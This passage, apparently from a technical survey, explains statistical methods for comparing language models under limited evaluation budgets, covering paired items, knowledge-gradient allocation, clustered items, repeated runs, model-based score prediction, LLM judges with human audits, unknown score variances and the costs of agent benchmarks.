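Even with pairing, comparing two close models takes many items. Suppose an evaluator wants an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of two points at the 5% level. If each model's scores have a standard deviation of 0.45 and the correlation between them is r = 0.5, she needs about 3,970 shared items. Kotawala shows in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* that a common shortcut, which adjusts an unpaired formula by the factor 1 − r, gives only half the required number when two models are close. Widely used planning tools make the same error. With half the items, she would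 have about a 51% chance of detecting the gap. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of language models, Kotawala found that 11 of 40 pairwise rankings were unresolved.

Shared items remove the noise from item difficulty but not the noise from the models' randomness. A language model generates text by repeatedly drawing the next token (a word or part of a word) at random, with probabilities that depend on the text so far. Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues, in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, use the same source of randomness for different models' draws. This is a literal form of common random numbers, but the evaluator needs control over how each model samples its tokens, which customers of commercial models seldom have.

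### How an independent-samples rule goes wrong

An adaptive policy usually gives models different numbers of items. If all models take their items from one queue, as in the design of Zouhar and colleagues, the items of a less-tested model B are a subset of the items of a more-tested model A. The variance of the difference between their raw averages is then

v/n_B + v(1 − 2r)/n_A

A formula for independent samples gives v/n_B + v/n_A instead.

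Suppose r = 0.6 and both models have answered the same 50 items, so the variance is 0.016v. If the evaluator now gives A another 50 items and B none, the variance rises to 0.018v, because the new items may be easier or harder than the first 50, which shifts A's average but not B's. The formula for independent samples would instead give a fall from 0.04v to 0.03v.

At r = 0.5, the term with n_A disappears, so further answers from A alone neither improve nor worsen the raw comparison. In Wang's measurements, r is typically about 0.5 for current models.

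The standard knowledge gradient makes this mistake because it updates each model's posterior separately. This does little harm with two models, since the rule alternates between them and their items stay matched. With more models, the sample counts become unequal because the rule samples models that are far behind less often.

Raw averages can even put the wrong model first. In the earlier example, A had 72 right answers out of 100 and B had 35 out of 50. Suppose B answered the first 50 items, and A got 34 of those right and 38 of the next 50. A leads by two points on the raw averages, but B leads by two points on the 50 items that both models answered.

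### Estimators that use the shared items

The evaluator can avoid the problem by comparing A and B only on the items they share. The variance then stays at 0.016v, and A's 50 extra answers don't affect the comparison.

Zouhar and colleagues fit their additive model to all the observed scores, predict the missing ones and average every model over the same items. With only two models and one queue, the estimated gap between the models equals their gap on the shared items. They use this method mainly because it lets the evaluator choose the order of the queue. If the hardest items came first, raw averages would put the less-tested models at a disadvantage.

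A regression estimate also makes use of A's extra answers. It adjusts B's average for the difficulty of the items B happened to get:

adjusted B = B's average + r × (A's average on all its items − A's average on the shared items)

In the example, with r = 0.6, this gives 0.70 + 0.6 × (0.72 − 0.68) = 0.724, slightly above A's 0.72.

The table shows the variance of the estimated gap when r = 0.6, both models start with the same 50 items, and the evaluator can collect 50 more answers.

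| Use of the next 50 answers | Estimate | True variance | Variance by the independent formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | Raw averages | 0.0160v | 0.0400v |
| All from A | Raw averages | 0.0180v | 0.0300v |
| All from A | Shared items only | 0.0160v | – |
| All from A | Regression | 0.0144v | – |
| 25 new items for both models | Raw averages | 0.0107v | 0.0267v |

The better estimators prevent the damage, but the choice of samples matters more. Giving both models 25 new items reduces the variance by a third, while the best use of 50 answers from model A alone reduces it by a tenth.

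Current evaluation methods still ignore much of this dependence. One allocation rule from Zouhar and colleagues calculates the certainty of each pairwise ranking from two separate variances, with no covariance term, even though their model of scores includes shared difficulty. Xie and colleagues treat configurations as independent and leave better use of the correlations to future work.

### Correlated beliefs are not correlated noise

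In 2009, Frazier, Powell and Dayanik extended the knowledge gradient to correlated beliefs. An evaluator's beliefs about two models are correlated if evidence that one is good makes her think better of the other, as it might for two versions from the same developer. Noise is correlated if both models tend to score above their true means on the same items and below them on others.

Suppose model A gets item 17 right. If models A and B are closely related, this is a reason to raise the estimate of B's true mean, even if we never test B on that item. If item 17 is easy, B will probably get it right too, but then neither right answer is much evidence of a high true mean.

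To represent correlated beliefs, let C(x, y) be the posterior covariance between the true means of models x and y. One more score from x moves the posterior mean of every model y by

C(y, x) / √(σ² + C(x, x)) × Z

where Z is the same standard normal variable for all the models. The knowledge gradient of x is again the expected rise in the highest posterior mean. If beliefs are independent, only x moves, and the formula reduces to the earlier s_x.

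For example, suppose the prior standard deviation is 0.1 for both A and B, the correlation between their true means is 0.8, and σ is 0.45. If A's average on 25 items is ten points above its prior mean, A's estimate rises by 5.5 points and B's by 4.4, even though B has answered no items. Using the correlation this way can save many samples in a search through hundreds of related prompts.

But the 2009 method still assumes that the noise in each score is independent of the noise in the others. An evaluator who applies it to models given the same items will mistake some of the variation caused by the choice of items for information about the models. The 2008 paper had already listed the inability to use common random numbers as a limitation of the knowledge gradient.

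### Choosing pairs instead of single models

Earlier work combined common random numbers with two-stage selection and with optimal computing budget allocation, according to Pearce, Poloczek and Branke. *Bayesian Optimization via Simulation with Pairwise Sampling and Correlated Prior Beliefs* (Xie, Frazier and Chick, 2016) combined correlated beliefs and correlated noise in a knowledge gradient policy. At each step, the policy samples either one alternative or two under the same random conditions.

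The value of seeing both scores has no simple formula. They therefore calculate the value of seeing only the difference between the scores, which can't be higher, and use it as a lower bound. Let P be the noise variance of the difference on one item, 2v(1 − r), and let Q be the posterior variance of the difference between the two true means. If no third model is close enough to matter, the value of the pair is

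s · f(−d/s), with s = Q/√(P + Q)

where d is the gap between the posterior means and f is the function from the original rule. The policy divides this value by the cost of the pair, so that it can compare pairs fairly with single samples.

Suppose again that A and B have posterior means of 0.72 and 0.70, and that their 100 and 50 earlier items were all different. With σ = 0.45, one more answer from B alone is worth 3.8 × 10⁻⁵. If the noise were uncorrelated, giving both models a new item would be worth 5.9 × 10⁻⁵, or 3.0 × 10⁻⁵ per answer, so the policy would test B alone. With r = 0.5, the pair is worth 3.9 × 10⁻⁴, or 1.9 × 10⁻⁴ per answer, which is five times the value of testing B alone, so the policy tests both models on the same item.

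Xie, Frazier and Chick prove that the value of a pair rises with the noise correlation. They also prove that the policy is consistent when the evaluator knows the prior and the noise covariances and the policy keeps considering every individual alternative and every pair. In their simulations, common random numbers gave a clear advantage, and Pearce and colleagues also call the speed-up significant.

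The policy needs changes before it can be used for model evaluation. The evaluator has to estimate r. The 2016 implementation also assumes one variance and one correlation for all pairs of models, but two models from the same developer probably resemble each other more than two from different developers. With right-or-wrong scores, a single pair of scores often can't change which model leads, so the evaluator would have to value blocks of pairs instead.

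The 2016 model also treats the noise at each step as independent of the noise at earlier steps. But a model evaluator can always give B an item that A answered earlier, and A's score is evidence of how hard that item is. If the evaluator knows A's true mean well, the noise variance of B's score falls from v to v(1 − r²). At r = 0.5, this is a 25% reduction, which grows to 44% if seven models with well-known means have answered the item. An old item is then a better choice than a new one, provided B would be the only model to answer the new one.

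### Eliminating models in step

Elimination keeps the items matched without any estimate of r. Successive Rejects drops the worst alternative after each round and gives every remaining alternative the same number of samples. *Cutting LLM Evaluation Costs with SySRs* (Lyu, Nejma and colleagues, 2026) adds paired comparisons. In its method, Synchronized Successive Rejects, all remaining models answer the same items, so item difficulty cancels when the evaluator decides which model to drop.

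With eight models and 4,000 answers, the classical schedule drops one model each time the remaining models have answered 225, 258, 300, 360, 450, 600 and 900 items each. The last two models have therefore both answered 900 items. Suppose scores have a standard deviation of σ = 0.45 and two models' scores on the same item have a correlation of r = 0.5. If the last two models answered the same items, the difference between their mean scores has a standard deviation of 0.015. It would be 0.021 if they had answered different items, and 0.020 if all eight models had answered the same 500 items.

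Lyu and colleagues prove a performance guarantee that improves as the models become more similar. On 15 standard benchmarks, their method had a lower average error rate than every competing method and needed the smallest budget to find the best model reliably in the worst case. They report that it can reduce the budget needed to find the best model by a factor of three. The method has no parameters to tune, a practical advantage over pairwise sampling with the knowledge gradient, which needs a prior and a noise correlation.

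Elimination is less flexible, because a model dropped after an unlucky start can't return. It also has to test every candidate in the first round, which uses up much of the budget when there are many. Xie and colleagues compared 1,500 configurations per subject on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice tests. At low budgets, their index policy did much better than a group of methods that included Synchronized Successive Rejects. But that version of the policy used a prior based on the benchmarks' own average scores, which a real evaluator wouldn't have.

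### Items in clusters

Many benchmarks contain groups of related items, such as several questions about one passage or several bugs from one software project. A model that misunderstands the passage may get every question about it wrong, so five answers about one passage contain less information than five answers about separate passages.

Survey statisticians measure the loss with the design effect. If items come in clusters of m, and two scores from the same cluster have correlation c, the variance of a model's average is larger than the independent formula gives by the factor

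1 + (m − 1)c

Suppose 500 items consist of 100 passages with five questions each, and c = 0.3. The design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2, so the average of the 500 answers is only as precise as the average of about 227 independent ones. With σ = 0.45, its standard deviation is 0.030, compared with 0.020 if all 500 answers were independent.

The knowledge gradient would use n_x = 500 when the effective sample size is 227. It would therefore underestimate both the remaining uncertainty about the model's average and how much that average could change with more answers about new passages.

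The order of the questions matters until the evaluator has run all of them. If the questions about each passage come together, the first 100 cover only 20 passages and the design effect is 2.2. If she shuffles all 500 questions, each of the first 100 shares its passage with an average of about 0.8 others among those 100, and the design effect is about 1.24. Shuffling therefore nearly doubles the information in the first 100 answers at no extra expense.

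A comparison between two models depends on how the differences in their scores are correlated, not the scores. If a passage is equally hard for A and B, its difficulty cancels in the difference, just as the difficulty of a single item does. But if A is better at legal texts and B at medical ones, the differences on questions about the same passage are still correlated, and the evaluator needs the design effect for those differences.

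### Several runs of the same item

Language models often give different answers to the same question when it is repeated. Wang separates the variance of a score into data noise, which comes from the choice of questions, and prediction noise, which comes from the model's varying answers to one question. Averaging over many runs removes prediction noise but leaves data noise.

On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems with 1,000 answers per problem, the standard error from data noise in paired comparisons was typically less than half that from prediction noise. At exactly half, data noise would account for a fifth of the paired variance and prediction noise for four fifths. With r = 0.5 for single scores and equal variances for both models, 60% of each model's variance would then be data noise, and the correlation between the two models' long-run averages on the same problems would be 0.83,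 compared with 0.5 for single scores.

Repeated runs of an item form a cluster, so the design effect applies to them too. With the figures above, four runs on each of 100 items have a design effect of 1 + 3 × 0.6 = 2.8 for one model's average, so the 400 answers give only as much precision as 143 answers to separate items. For a paired difference, data noise is only a fifth of the variance, so the design effect is 1.6 and the 400 answers per model give as much precision as 250 answers to separate items.

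New items are therefore a better use of the budget than repeated runs on the same items, as long as unused items remain. After that, repeated runs still help. If two models have each answered all 500 items once, going from one run per item to four reduces the variance of their difference by 60%.

The gain can be larger for closely related models. Wang used the 500 software tasks of SWE-bench Verified to compare two training runs that began from the same checkpoint (a saved state of the model). With one answer per task, the paired difference was 1.7 standard errors, which is not significant at the 5% level. Averaging the scores over five consecutive checkpoints raised it to 3.5 standard errors.

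### A finite test set

Evaluators usually give a model each benchmark item once, without replacement. If only the average over those N items matters, the unanswered items are the only source of uncertainty. The variance of an average over n of them is then approximately

(v/n)(1 − n/N)

where the factor 1 − n/N is the finite-population correction. After 400 of 500 items, with σ = 0.45, the standard deviation is 0.010 instead of 0.0225. After all 500, it is zero.

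Xie and colleagues derive a Bayesian version. If m items remain and w is the posterior variance of the model's mean over all possible items, the posterior variance of its benchmark average is

(m²w + mσ²)/N²

The first term reflects uncertainty about the model, and the second reflects random variation in the remaining items. With a flat prior and 400 answers, w = 0.2025/400, and the formula gives the same standard deviation of 0.010.

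With a flat prior, the correction doesn't change which model the knowledge gradient selects, as long as every model has items left. The best estimate of the benchmark average is still the average of the scores so far, so the next answer moves it by the same amount as it would without the correction. Once a model has answered every item, testing it again has no value, so it is no longer a candidate. The correction matters more for rules that use the posterior variance itself, such as the improved knowledge gradient, and for rules that calculate the value of a long block of answers, because a block can't contain more answers than there are items left.

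The correction applies only if the goal is to measure the average over those particular items. If the goal is to estimate an average over future customers' questions, the ordinary formula holds even after every item has been run.

Even for a fixed benchmark, running every item removes the uncertainty only if one recorded answer per item counts as the truth. If the target is the model's expected score on these items, the prediction noise remains. If that noise accounts for 40% of the variance, one complete run of 500 items still leaves a standard deviation of 0.013 in the estimated score.

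### Predicted scores for unanswered items

For fixed benchmarks, Tolochinsky and colleagues use predictions for the cells of the score table they haven't evaluated. Their method, PULSE, represents each model and each item with a short list of numbers. It multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds up the products and converts the sum into the probability of a correct answer. This is called a low-rank factorization because a few numbers per row and column stand in for the whole table. PULSE estimates the items' numbers from older models, keeps them fixed, and fits the new models' numbers as their scores come in.

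The predictions may be wrong, so PULSE corrects them with each new answer. At each step, it draws one unanswered item at random and estimates the model's benchmark average as

[sum of known scores + λ × sum of predictions for unanswered items + U × (new score − λ × its prediction)] / N

Here U is the number of unanswered items before the draw, and λ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to the predictions. The last term scales up the error of one randomly chosen prediction to represent the errors of all U. Averaged over all possible draws, this term exactly corrects the predictions' errors, so the estimate is unbiased even if the predictions are poor.

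Suppose a model has answered 100 of 500 items and got 70 right, and the predictions for the other 400 add up to 288. The prediction for the next item is 0.9. With λ = 1, a right answer gives an estimate of (70 + 288 + 400 × 0.1)/500 = 0.796, and a wrong one gives (70 + 288 − 400 × 0.9)/500 = −0.004. Single estimates vary this widely, so PULSE averages the estimates from all of the model's steps.

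If ρ is the correlation between predicted and true scores on the unanswered items, the best λ multiplies the variance by at most 1 − ρ². A correlation of 0.6 therefore removes at least 36% of the variance. The best λ depends on scores that the evaluator hasn't seen, so PULSE estimates it from earlier steps.

Good predictions can reduce the variance of a comparison as much as pairing does. Under the additive model, perfect knowledge of every item's difficulty would give ρ² = r. The variance of the difference between two models would then be about 2v(1 − r)/n, even if each had answered a different random set of n items. The method therefore avoids much of the problem with unequal sample counts, to the extent that its predictions are accurate.

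Tolochinsky and colleagues tested PULSE on scores from about 4,400 models on six benchmarks. They trained the predictor on the older half of the models and compared the newer half in groups of 1,000, with a gap of one, two or three points between the best two. To find the best model in 95% of runs, PULSE needed up to 46% fewer answers than UCB-E, an upper confidence bound policy designed for best-arm identification. A version that treated predictions as real scores did worst at every budget, even worse than the version that made no predictions.

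This is good evidence for the correction, because all three methods chose models in the same general way and differed in how they estimated the averages. The saving depends on a large archive of earlier scores on the same items. An evaluator with new questions from her own customers has no such archive and would have to estimate the questions' difficulty from the few models she is testing. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Hsu and Shekhar, 2026) also uses earlier models' scores, but to evaluate a single new model on a fixed set of questions.

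### One judge for every answer

For tasks without a single right answer, evaluators often use another language model as a judge. If the judge favours long answers, it may overrate a wordy model on every item. Averaging over more items doesn't remove this error, because it is the same throughout that model's scores. Pairing removes only the part of the judge's leniency or strictness that applies equally to all the models.

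Suppose this error varies between models with a standard deviation of 0.02, and σ is 0.45. With 500 items, the standard deviation of a model's average around its true mean is 0.028, compared with 0.020 if the judge had no such error. With the error, the standard deviation is still 0.020 at 50,000 items. No allocation policy can remove this error, and a consistent policy will eventually find the model the judge rates highest, which may not be the best model.

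The remedy is to have people check some of the judge's scores. Tolochinsky and colleagues cite 2026 work by Ruicheng Ao and colleagues on selecting the best alternative with automatic judges and a limited number of human audits. A correction like the one in PULSE applies here, with the judge's scores in place of the predictions. The judge grades all of a model's answers, and people grade a random sample of them. The evaluator then adds the average difference between the human and automatic grades to the judge's average.

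If people and the judge disagree on 10% of right-or-wrong grades, equally often in each direction, the difference between their grades has a variance of 0.10, about half the variance of a human grade. With 200 human grades per model, the standard deviation of the corrected average is about 0.022, compared with 0.032 from the human grades alone. To reduce this to 0.010, she would need about 1,000 human grades per model.

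## Is the variance of a model's score known?

The knowledge gradient's formula uses σ, the standard deviation of a single score, and the simplest version uses the same σ for every model. The examples so far have mostly used 0.45. Whether an evaluator can choose σ before she starts depends on how she scores the answers.

### Right-or-wrong scores

If a model answers a fraction p of items correctly, a single right-or-wrong score has variance p(1 − p), so the mean determines the variance. The standard deviation changes slowly with p near 0.5 and quickly near 1.

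| Accuracy | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of one score | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.10 |

For models that score between 60% and 80%, a common σ of 0.45 is off by at most 0.05. An error of this size hardly matters, particularly if it goes in the same direction for every model. In the earlier example, the rule ranks model B first, then A, then C, and the order would be the same if σ were half or twice as large.

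For a model with accuracy near 95%, assuming a standard deviation of 0.45 per answer overstates the variance more than fourfold. A prior with a standard deviation of 0.10 would then count as much as 20 answers instead of fewer than five. Any rule that plans over the remaining budget would also greatly underestimate the information gained from spending it.

Models that are hard to tell apart have similar variances, because the variance depends only on the mean. At 95% and 93%, the standard deviations are 0.22 and 0.26. The standard deviations differ greatly only when the scores are far apart. For example, a rival at 80% has a standard deviation of 0.40, compared with 0.22 for a leader at 95%. If the rule uses a common σ, the ratio of the rival's samples to the leader's is only a little more than half what it would be with the correct values. But the rival is 15 points behind, so this rarely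 affects the final choice.

### Ratings, partial credit and long tasks

For other scores between 0 and 1, the mean m only sets an upper limit on the variance. Any such score y satisfies y² ≤ y, so the average of y² is at most m and the variance is at most m − m², or m(1 − m). Right-or-wrong scores reach this limit, but other scores can have a much smaller variance.

Suppose a judge rates answers from 1 to 5 and the evaluator rescales the ratings to run from 0 to 1. If the judge gives a 4 to 80% of answers and splits the rest equally between 3 and 5, the mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.11. Right-or-wrong scores with the same mean would have a standard deviation of 0.43 and 15 times the variance.

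Variance can differ just as much between models on long agent tasks, in which a model takes many steps and earns credit for each stage it completes. One model might complete half the stages of every task, while another completes all the stages of half the tasks and none of the others. Both average 0.5, but the first has a variance of zero and the second a variance of 0.25. The evaluator can't know in advance which kind of model she has, so she needs to estimate the variance.

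Zouhar and colleagues checked how much models' variances differ in human ratings of machine translation. Ratings of individual items roughly followed Beta distributions on a scale from 0 to 100, and the models' averages were close to normally distributed. Better models tended to have slightly lower variances, as expected when averages are near the top of a bounded scale.

They also simulated 50 models on 500 items. One of the allocation policies used each model's own estimated variance, and another sampled models according to their current rank and ignored the variances. They scored each policy by a rank correlation that gives the top places the most weight. With equal noise, the variance-based policy scored 0.975 and the rank-based policy 0.977. With unequal noise, the scores were 0.973 and 0.970.

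These differences are small, and the two policies differ in more than how they use variances. The simulation also made the noise larger for better models, the opposite of the pattern in the real ratings. Still, the simulation gives little reason to think that moderately unequal variances do much harm.

### The danger of a short start

An unknown variance can be estimated by giving every model a few items and calculating its sample variance. Using that estimate in the formula as if it were the true variance, which statisticians call plugging in the estimate, can fail badly when items are scored right or wrong and each model has answered only a few.

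A model with 90% accuracy has a 59% chance of getting its first five items all right. Its average is then 1 and its sample variance is zero. In the knowledge gradient's formula, zero variance implies that another answer can't move the average, so the value of testing the model is zero. The rule therefore never tests it again, and the estimate stays at 1.

With a flat prior, a model that has made even one mistake can never reach an average of 1, so the evaluator perversely spends the rest of her budget on models that have made a mistake, then selects one that has made none in five items. Among eight models that are each right 70% of the time, there is a 77% chance that at least one answers its first five items correctly.

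A longer start helps, but less so for strong models.

| Accuracy | First 5 items all right | First 20 | First 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 17% | 0.08% | almost never |
| 90% | 59% | 12% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 8% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 61% |

Zouhar and colleagues started with five items per model in their translation experiments. Their variance-based policy has the same weakness in principle, because one more item can't increase the calculated certainty about a model whose sample variance is zero. But the policy still tied for the best result in their simulation with right-or-wrong scores. So the weakness doesn't necessarily ruin a ranking of 50 models, although an average over 100 runs could hide some bad individual choices.

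Normally distributed scores never have a sample variance of exactly zero, but it can be very small by chance. Wu and Zhou (2018), in *Analyzing and Provably Improving Fixed Budget Ranking and Selection Algorithms*, showed that this is enough to slow down optimal computing budget allocation. They proved that with K alternatives, n₀ starting samples each and a total budget of T, the probability of a wrong selection is at least

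C · T^(−(K − 1)(n₀ − 1))

for some positive constant C. This is a power of T, so it eventually exceeds any error that shrinks exponentially, even though the sampling proportions still converge to their targets.

For two alternatives and five starting samples the power is −4, but for eight alternatives and ten starting samples it is −63. A bound that falls so quickly is unlikely to matter at practical budgets. Right-or-wrong scores are worse than the theorem's case because the chance that a model starts with a sample variance of zero doesn't depend on the total budget. The plug-in knowledge gradient with a fixed start therefore isn't even consistent for such scores.

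In *Online Supplement to ‘Myopic Allocation Policy with Asymptotically Optimal Sampling Rate’*, Peng and Fu ran simulations with unknown variances and ten starting samples per alternative. In one, the best of ten alternatives was one unit ahead of the others and the standard deviation was six. Optimal computing budget allocation did best up to about 1,000 samples, then improved more slowly than two rules that used Bayesian updating to account for uncertainty about the variances. On randomly generated problems, its performance levelled off after about 200 samples.

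Peng and Fu suggest that poor estimates of the unknown parameters are the cause. That is plausible, but the means were unknown too, and an unlucky early average could have the same effect as a poor variance estimate.

### The knowledge gradient with unknown variance

A Bayesian evaluator can treat both the mean and the variance as unknown and update her beliefs about them together. Chick, Branke and Schmidt derived the resulting one-step rule in 2007 and called it LL1, with LL standing for linear loss. Frazier, Powell and Dayanik gave the same rule in the conclusion of their 2008 paper, as the version of the knowledge gradient for unknown variance.

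With a flat prior, let S_x be the sample standard deviation of model x after n_x answers. The coming change in its posterior mean now follows Student's t distribution, which resembles the normal distribution but has heavier tails. Its shape depends on the degrees of freedom, ν = n_x − 1, and it approaches the normal distribution as ν grows. The rule is

KG(x) = s_x · Ψ(d_x / s_x), with s_x = S_x / √(n_x(n_x + 1))

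Ψ(u) = [(ν + u²)/(ν − 1)] · φ_ν(u) − u · [1 − Φ_ν(u)]

Here d_x is the same gap as before, φ_ν is the density of the t distribution, and Φ_ν(u) is the area under it to the left of u. The formula requires ν to be greater than 1, so every model needs at least three answers before the formula can be used.

If the sample standard deviations of A, B and C are all 0.45, the two versions of the rule give the following values.

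| Model | Answers | Gap | Value with known σ | Value with unknown σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0.02 | 3.7 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| B | 50 | 0.02 | 3.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| C | 25 | 0.12 | 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 1.9 × 10⁻⁹ |

The order stays the same, but the value of testing C rises by a factor of more than 100,000. C would need a score of about 3.7 on its next item to take the lead. Such a score is nearly impossible if σ is known to be 0.45, but it is less surprising if σ is estimated from 25 answers, because the estimate could be much too low.

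The extra computation is negligible, since the evaluator only has to store a sum of squared scores for each model and evaluate a different distribution. The cost in samples can be larger. With a known variance, the value of testing a model falls roughly like e^(−n²d²/(2σ²)) as its number of answers n grows. With an unknown variance, it falls roughly like

(1 + nd²/S²)^(−n/2)

which is slower, especially for models with large gaps. The rule equalises these values, so it tests distant models more often. Suppose the runner-up is 0.02 behind the leader, another model is 0.10 behind, and both have a standard deviation of 0.45. By the time the runner-up has 1,000 answers, the known-variance rule has given the distant model about 200, and the unknown-variance rule about 370. As the budget grows further, the shares drift slowly towards equal allocation.

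The extra testing protects against a bad variance estimate early in an evaluation, but later it wastes samples, because the knowledge gradient already tests distant models too often. The heavy tails also make little sense for scores that can't go above 1. With a flat prior, the new formula still fails after five right answers in a row, because S_x is zero, which makes the value of another test zero too.

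### How much does not knowing the variance matter?

If the evaluator avoids these failures, the unknown variance itself costs her little. Jourdan, Degenne and Kaufmann (2022), in *Dealing with Unknown Variances in Best-Arm Identification*, studied this in the fixed-confidence setting, with normally distributed scores. Let D be the largest value, over all rivals, of the squared gap to the best alternative divided by the smaller of the two variances. They proved that when the permitted error is small, not knowing the variances multiplies the number of samples required by at most

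D / log(1 + D)

If every rival is within ten points of the best model and all standard deviations are 0.45, then D is 0.049 and the increase is at most 2.5%. The bound is looser when some rival is far behind, but such a rival is easy to rule out. In their experiments, rules that plugged in the sample variances did about as well as rules designed for unknown variances. Although their result is not about fixed budgets, it suggests that the difficulty comes from bad early estimates rather than from having to estimate at all.

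A related question is whether the best proportions change. Ilya Ryzhov had found in 2016 that they might. He studied expected improvement, which gives almost every sample to the leader whether or not the variances are known. When they are known, it divides the remaining samples among the rivals in inverse proportion to (gap/σ)², just as optimal computing budget allocation does. When they are unknown, the division is in inverse proportion to

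log(1 + (gap/σ)²)

Ryzhov asked whether the best allocation changes in the same way. Du, Gao and Ryzhov (2025) proved in *Revisiting an Open Question in Ranking and Selection Under Unknown Variances* that it does change. Their performance measure, the posterior probability of a wrong selection, shrinks more slowly for any given allocation when the variances are unknown, because an observed gap could partly reflect a variance that is larger than it seems. The best allocation still makes the leader's comparison with each rival equally certain, but the formula for that certainty contains logarithms. If the leader gets far more samples than any rival, the best division among the rivals simplifies to the one that expected improvement produces.

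Not knowing the variance barely changes the allocation when each measurement is a single answer. With σ = 0.45 and two rivals 0.02 and 0.10 behind the leader, the closer rival should get 25 times as many samples as the other if the variance is known, and 24.4 times as many if it isn't. The difference matters more when each measurement is the average of many answers, because the gaps are then large compared with the noise. If each measurement averages 100 independent answers, its standard deviation is 0.045, and not knowing the variance lowers the ratio from 25 to about 10. An evaluator who averages answers can do better by keeping the individual scores, which give a good estimate of the variance from the first batch.

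Du and colleagues left a numerical comparison to later work, but they report Ryzhov's finding that the unknown-variance version of expected improvement did better in practice than the known-variance version.

### When the noise model has the wrong shape

An evaluator can be wrong about the distribution of the scores, not just their variance. In *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, Kher, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that adaptive allocation can make such a mistake worse. They test one system at a time, so their policy allocates repeat runs among items rather than models.

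One of their experiments used 100 prompt-response pairs, with two language models as judges that rated each response from 1 to 5. The researchers wanted to count the pairs that each judge would rate 5 more than 75% of the time. They read each judge's rating probabilities from the model and drew simulated ratings from them, so they knew the true counts, which were 10 for one judge and 19 for the other.

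They compared two models of the ratings. The Dirichlet model gives each of the five ratings its own probability, with no constraint except that the five add up to one. The ordinal-probit model assumes that each item has a hidden quality, that each rating adds normal noise to it, and that fixed cut-off points turn the sum into a rating. The ordinal-probit model needs less data because a rating of 5 is also evidence that 4 is likely, but it can't represent a judge who often gives both 1 and 5 to the same response.

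Under the Dirichlet model, adaptive allocation needed 81% to 88% fewer ratings to match the final accuracy of equal allocation. The 90% credible intervals, which should contain the true count in about 90% of runs, contained it in 98% to 100%. For some items, the judge Gemma-4-31B gave ratings that peaked at both ends of the scale. The ordinal-probit model fitted this judge's ratings badly, and its 90% intervals contained the true count in only 13% to 23% of runs.

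Adaptive allocation concentrated the ratings on the items that looked most uncertain, which were the ones whose ratings had two peaks. The extra ratings narrowed the intervals around a wrong answer. Equal allocation would have spread the ratings over many items that the model described well.

A comparison of average scores should be less sensitive to the shape of the score distribution than an estimate of the chance of a rating of 5, which depends on it directly. The average of several hundred scores is close to normally distributed even if the distribution of individual scores has two peaks. But the mechanism could affect the knowledge gradient too. If the noise model understates the uncertainty about an AI model, the rule tests that AI model too rarely to discover the error. A histogram of the first scores would reveal two peaks before the adaptive part of the evaluation begins.

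### Safeguards

The simplest protection is to collect a minimum number of initial answers from every model. Wu and Zhou note that the usual advice is 5 to 20 samples per alternative, which is too few for strong models with right-or-wrong scores. They proved that the error shrinks exponentially again if the initial sample grows in proportion to the total budget. With eight models and a budget of 4,000 answers, using a tenth of the budget for the initial sample gives each model 50 answers. A model with 90% accuracy is very unlikely to get all 50 right, but one with 99% accuracy could easily do so.

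A prior keeps the estimated variance above zero for strong models as well. For right-or-wrong scores, the evaluator can start from a uniform prior and calculate the variance from the posterior mean. Five right answers out of five then give a mean of 6/7 and a standard deviation of 0.35 instead of zero. Using this value in the normal formula also avoids the exact zeros that occur when one more answer can't change the leader. For ratings, she can do the same by adding one imaginary rating in each category.

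For partial credit and other scores, she can combine each model's sample variance with an earlier guess:

estimated variance = (ν₀s₀² + (n − 1)S²) / (ν₀ + n − 1)

Here s₀² is the guess and ν₀ is the number of degrees of freedom it counts as. With s₀ = 0.45 and ν₀ = 20, a model with five identical scores gets an estimated standard deviation of 0.41. After 200 answers, the guess has less than a tenth of the weight.

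The choice of prior can matter a great deal near the top of the scale. Kher and colleagues tried five symmetric priors on JailbreakBench, a set of harmful requests that a model should refuse. They estimated how many of 100 requests the model refused more than 95% of the time. With an average of five runs per request, the error in this estimate differed by about 60 requests between the best and worst priors under equal allocation, and by about 70 under adaptive allocation. Five runs can't distinguish a refusal rate of 94% from one of 99%, so the prior largely determined the estimate. The prior has much less effect when a model has hundreds of answers.

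The guess s₀² can come from the other models. With five roughly normal scores, a single model's sample variance has a standard error of about 71% of the true variance. Averaging the sample variances of eight models reduces this to about 25% if the models answered different items, or about 41% if they answered the same items and their scores have a correlation of 0.5. Pooling works best when the variances are similar, as they were in the translation ratings. If one model's scores vary much more than the others', its own data will gradually outweigh the pooled value in the weighted formula.

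The evaluator can also limit the damage from an unforeseen error by giving every model a small fixed chance of selection at each step. Zouhar and colleagues proved that the estimated ranking then converges to the true one as the budget grows, provided that the order of the items is unbiased and every item costs the same. With eight models, a 1% chance for each would use about 320 of 4,000 answers and give each model about 40 more, even one whose estimated variance was zero.

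## Do the budgets of frontier model comparisons suit a sequential rule?

The more an answer costs, the more an evaluator can gain by choosing carefully which model to test next. In 2026 answers can be very expensive, particularly from AI agents, which use tools over many steps to complete one task. But the most expensive tests tend to have few items, and the leading models often have similar scores.

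### What recent comparisons spent

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports spending $40,000 on 21,730 attempts at tasks, or about $1.84 per attempt. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) found that a single software task on this leaderboard cost anywhere from $0.08 to $32.00, depending on the model and its scaffold, the program that gives the model its tools and runs its steps. The median costs of one run on each of seven benchmarks add up to about $800 per agent.

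The company Artificial Analysis combines nine evaluations into an Intelligence Index. For the version launched in October 2026, it reported average costs of $0.96 to $13.04 per task among ten leading models (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Claude Fable 5.2, released in November, costs $26.54 per task, according to the company's *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. These figures leave out repeated runs, so the company's real spending is higher.

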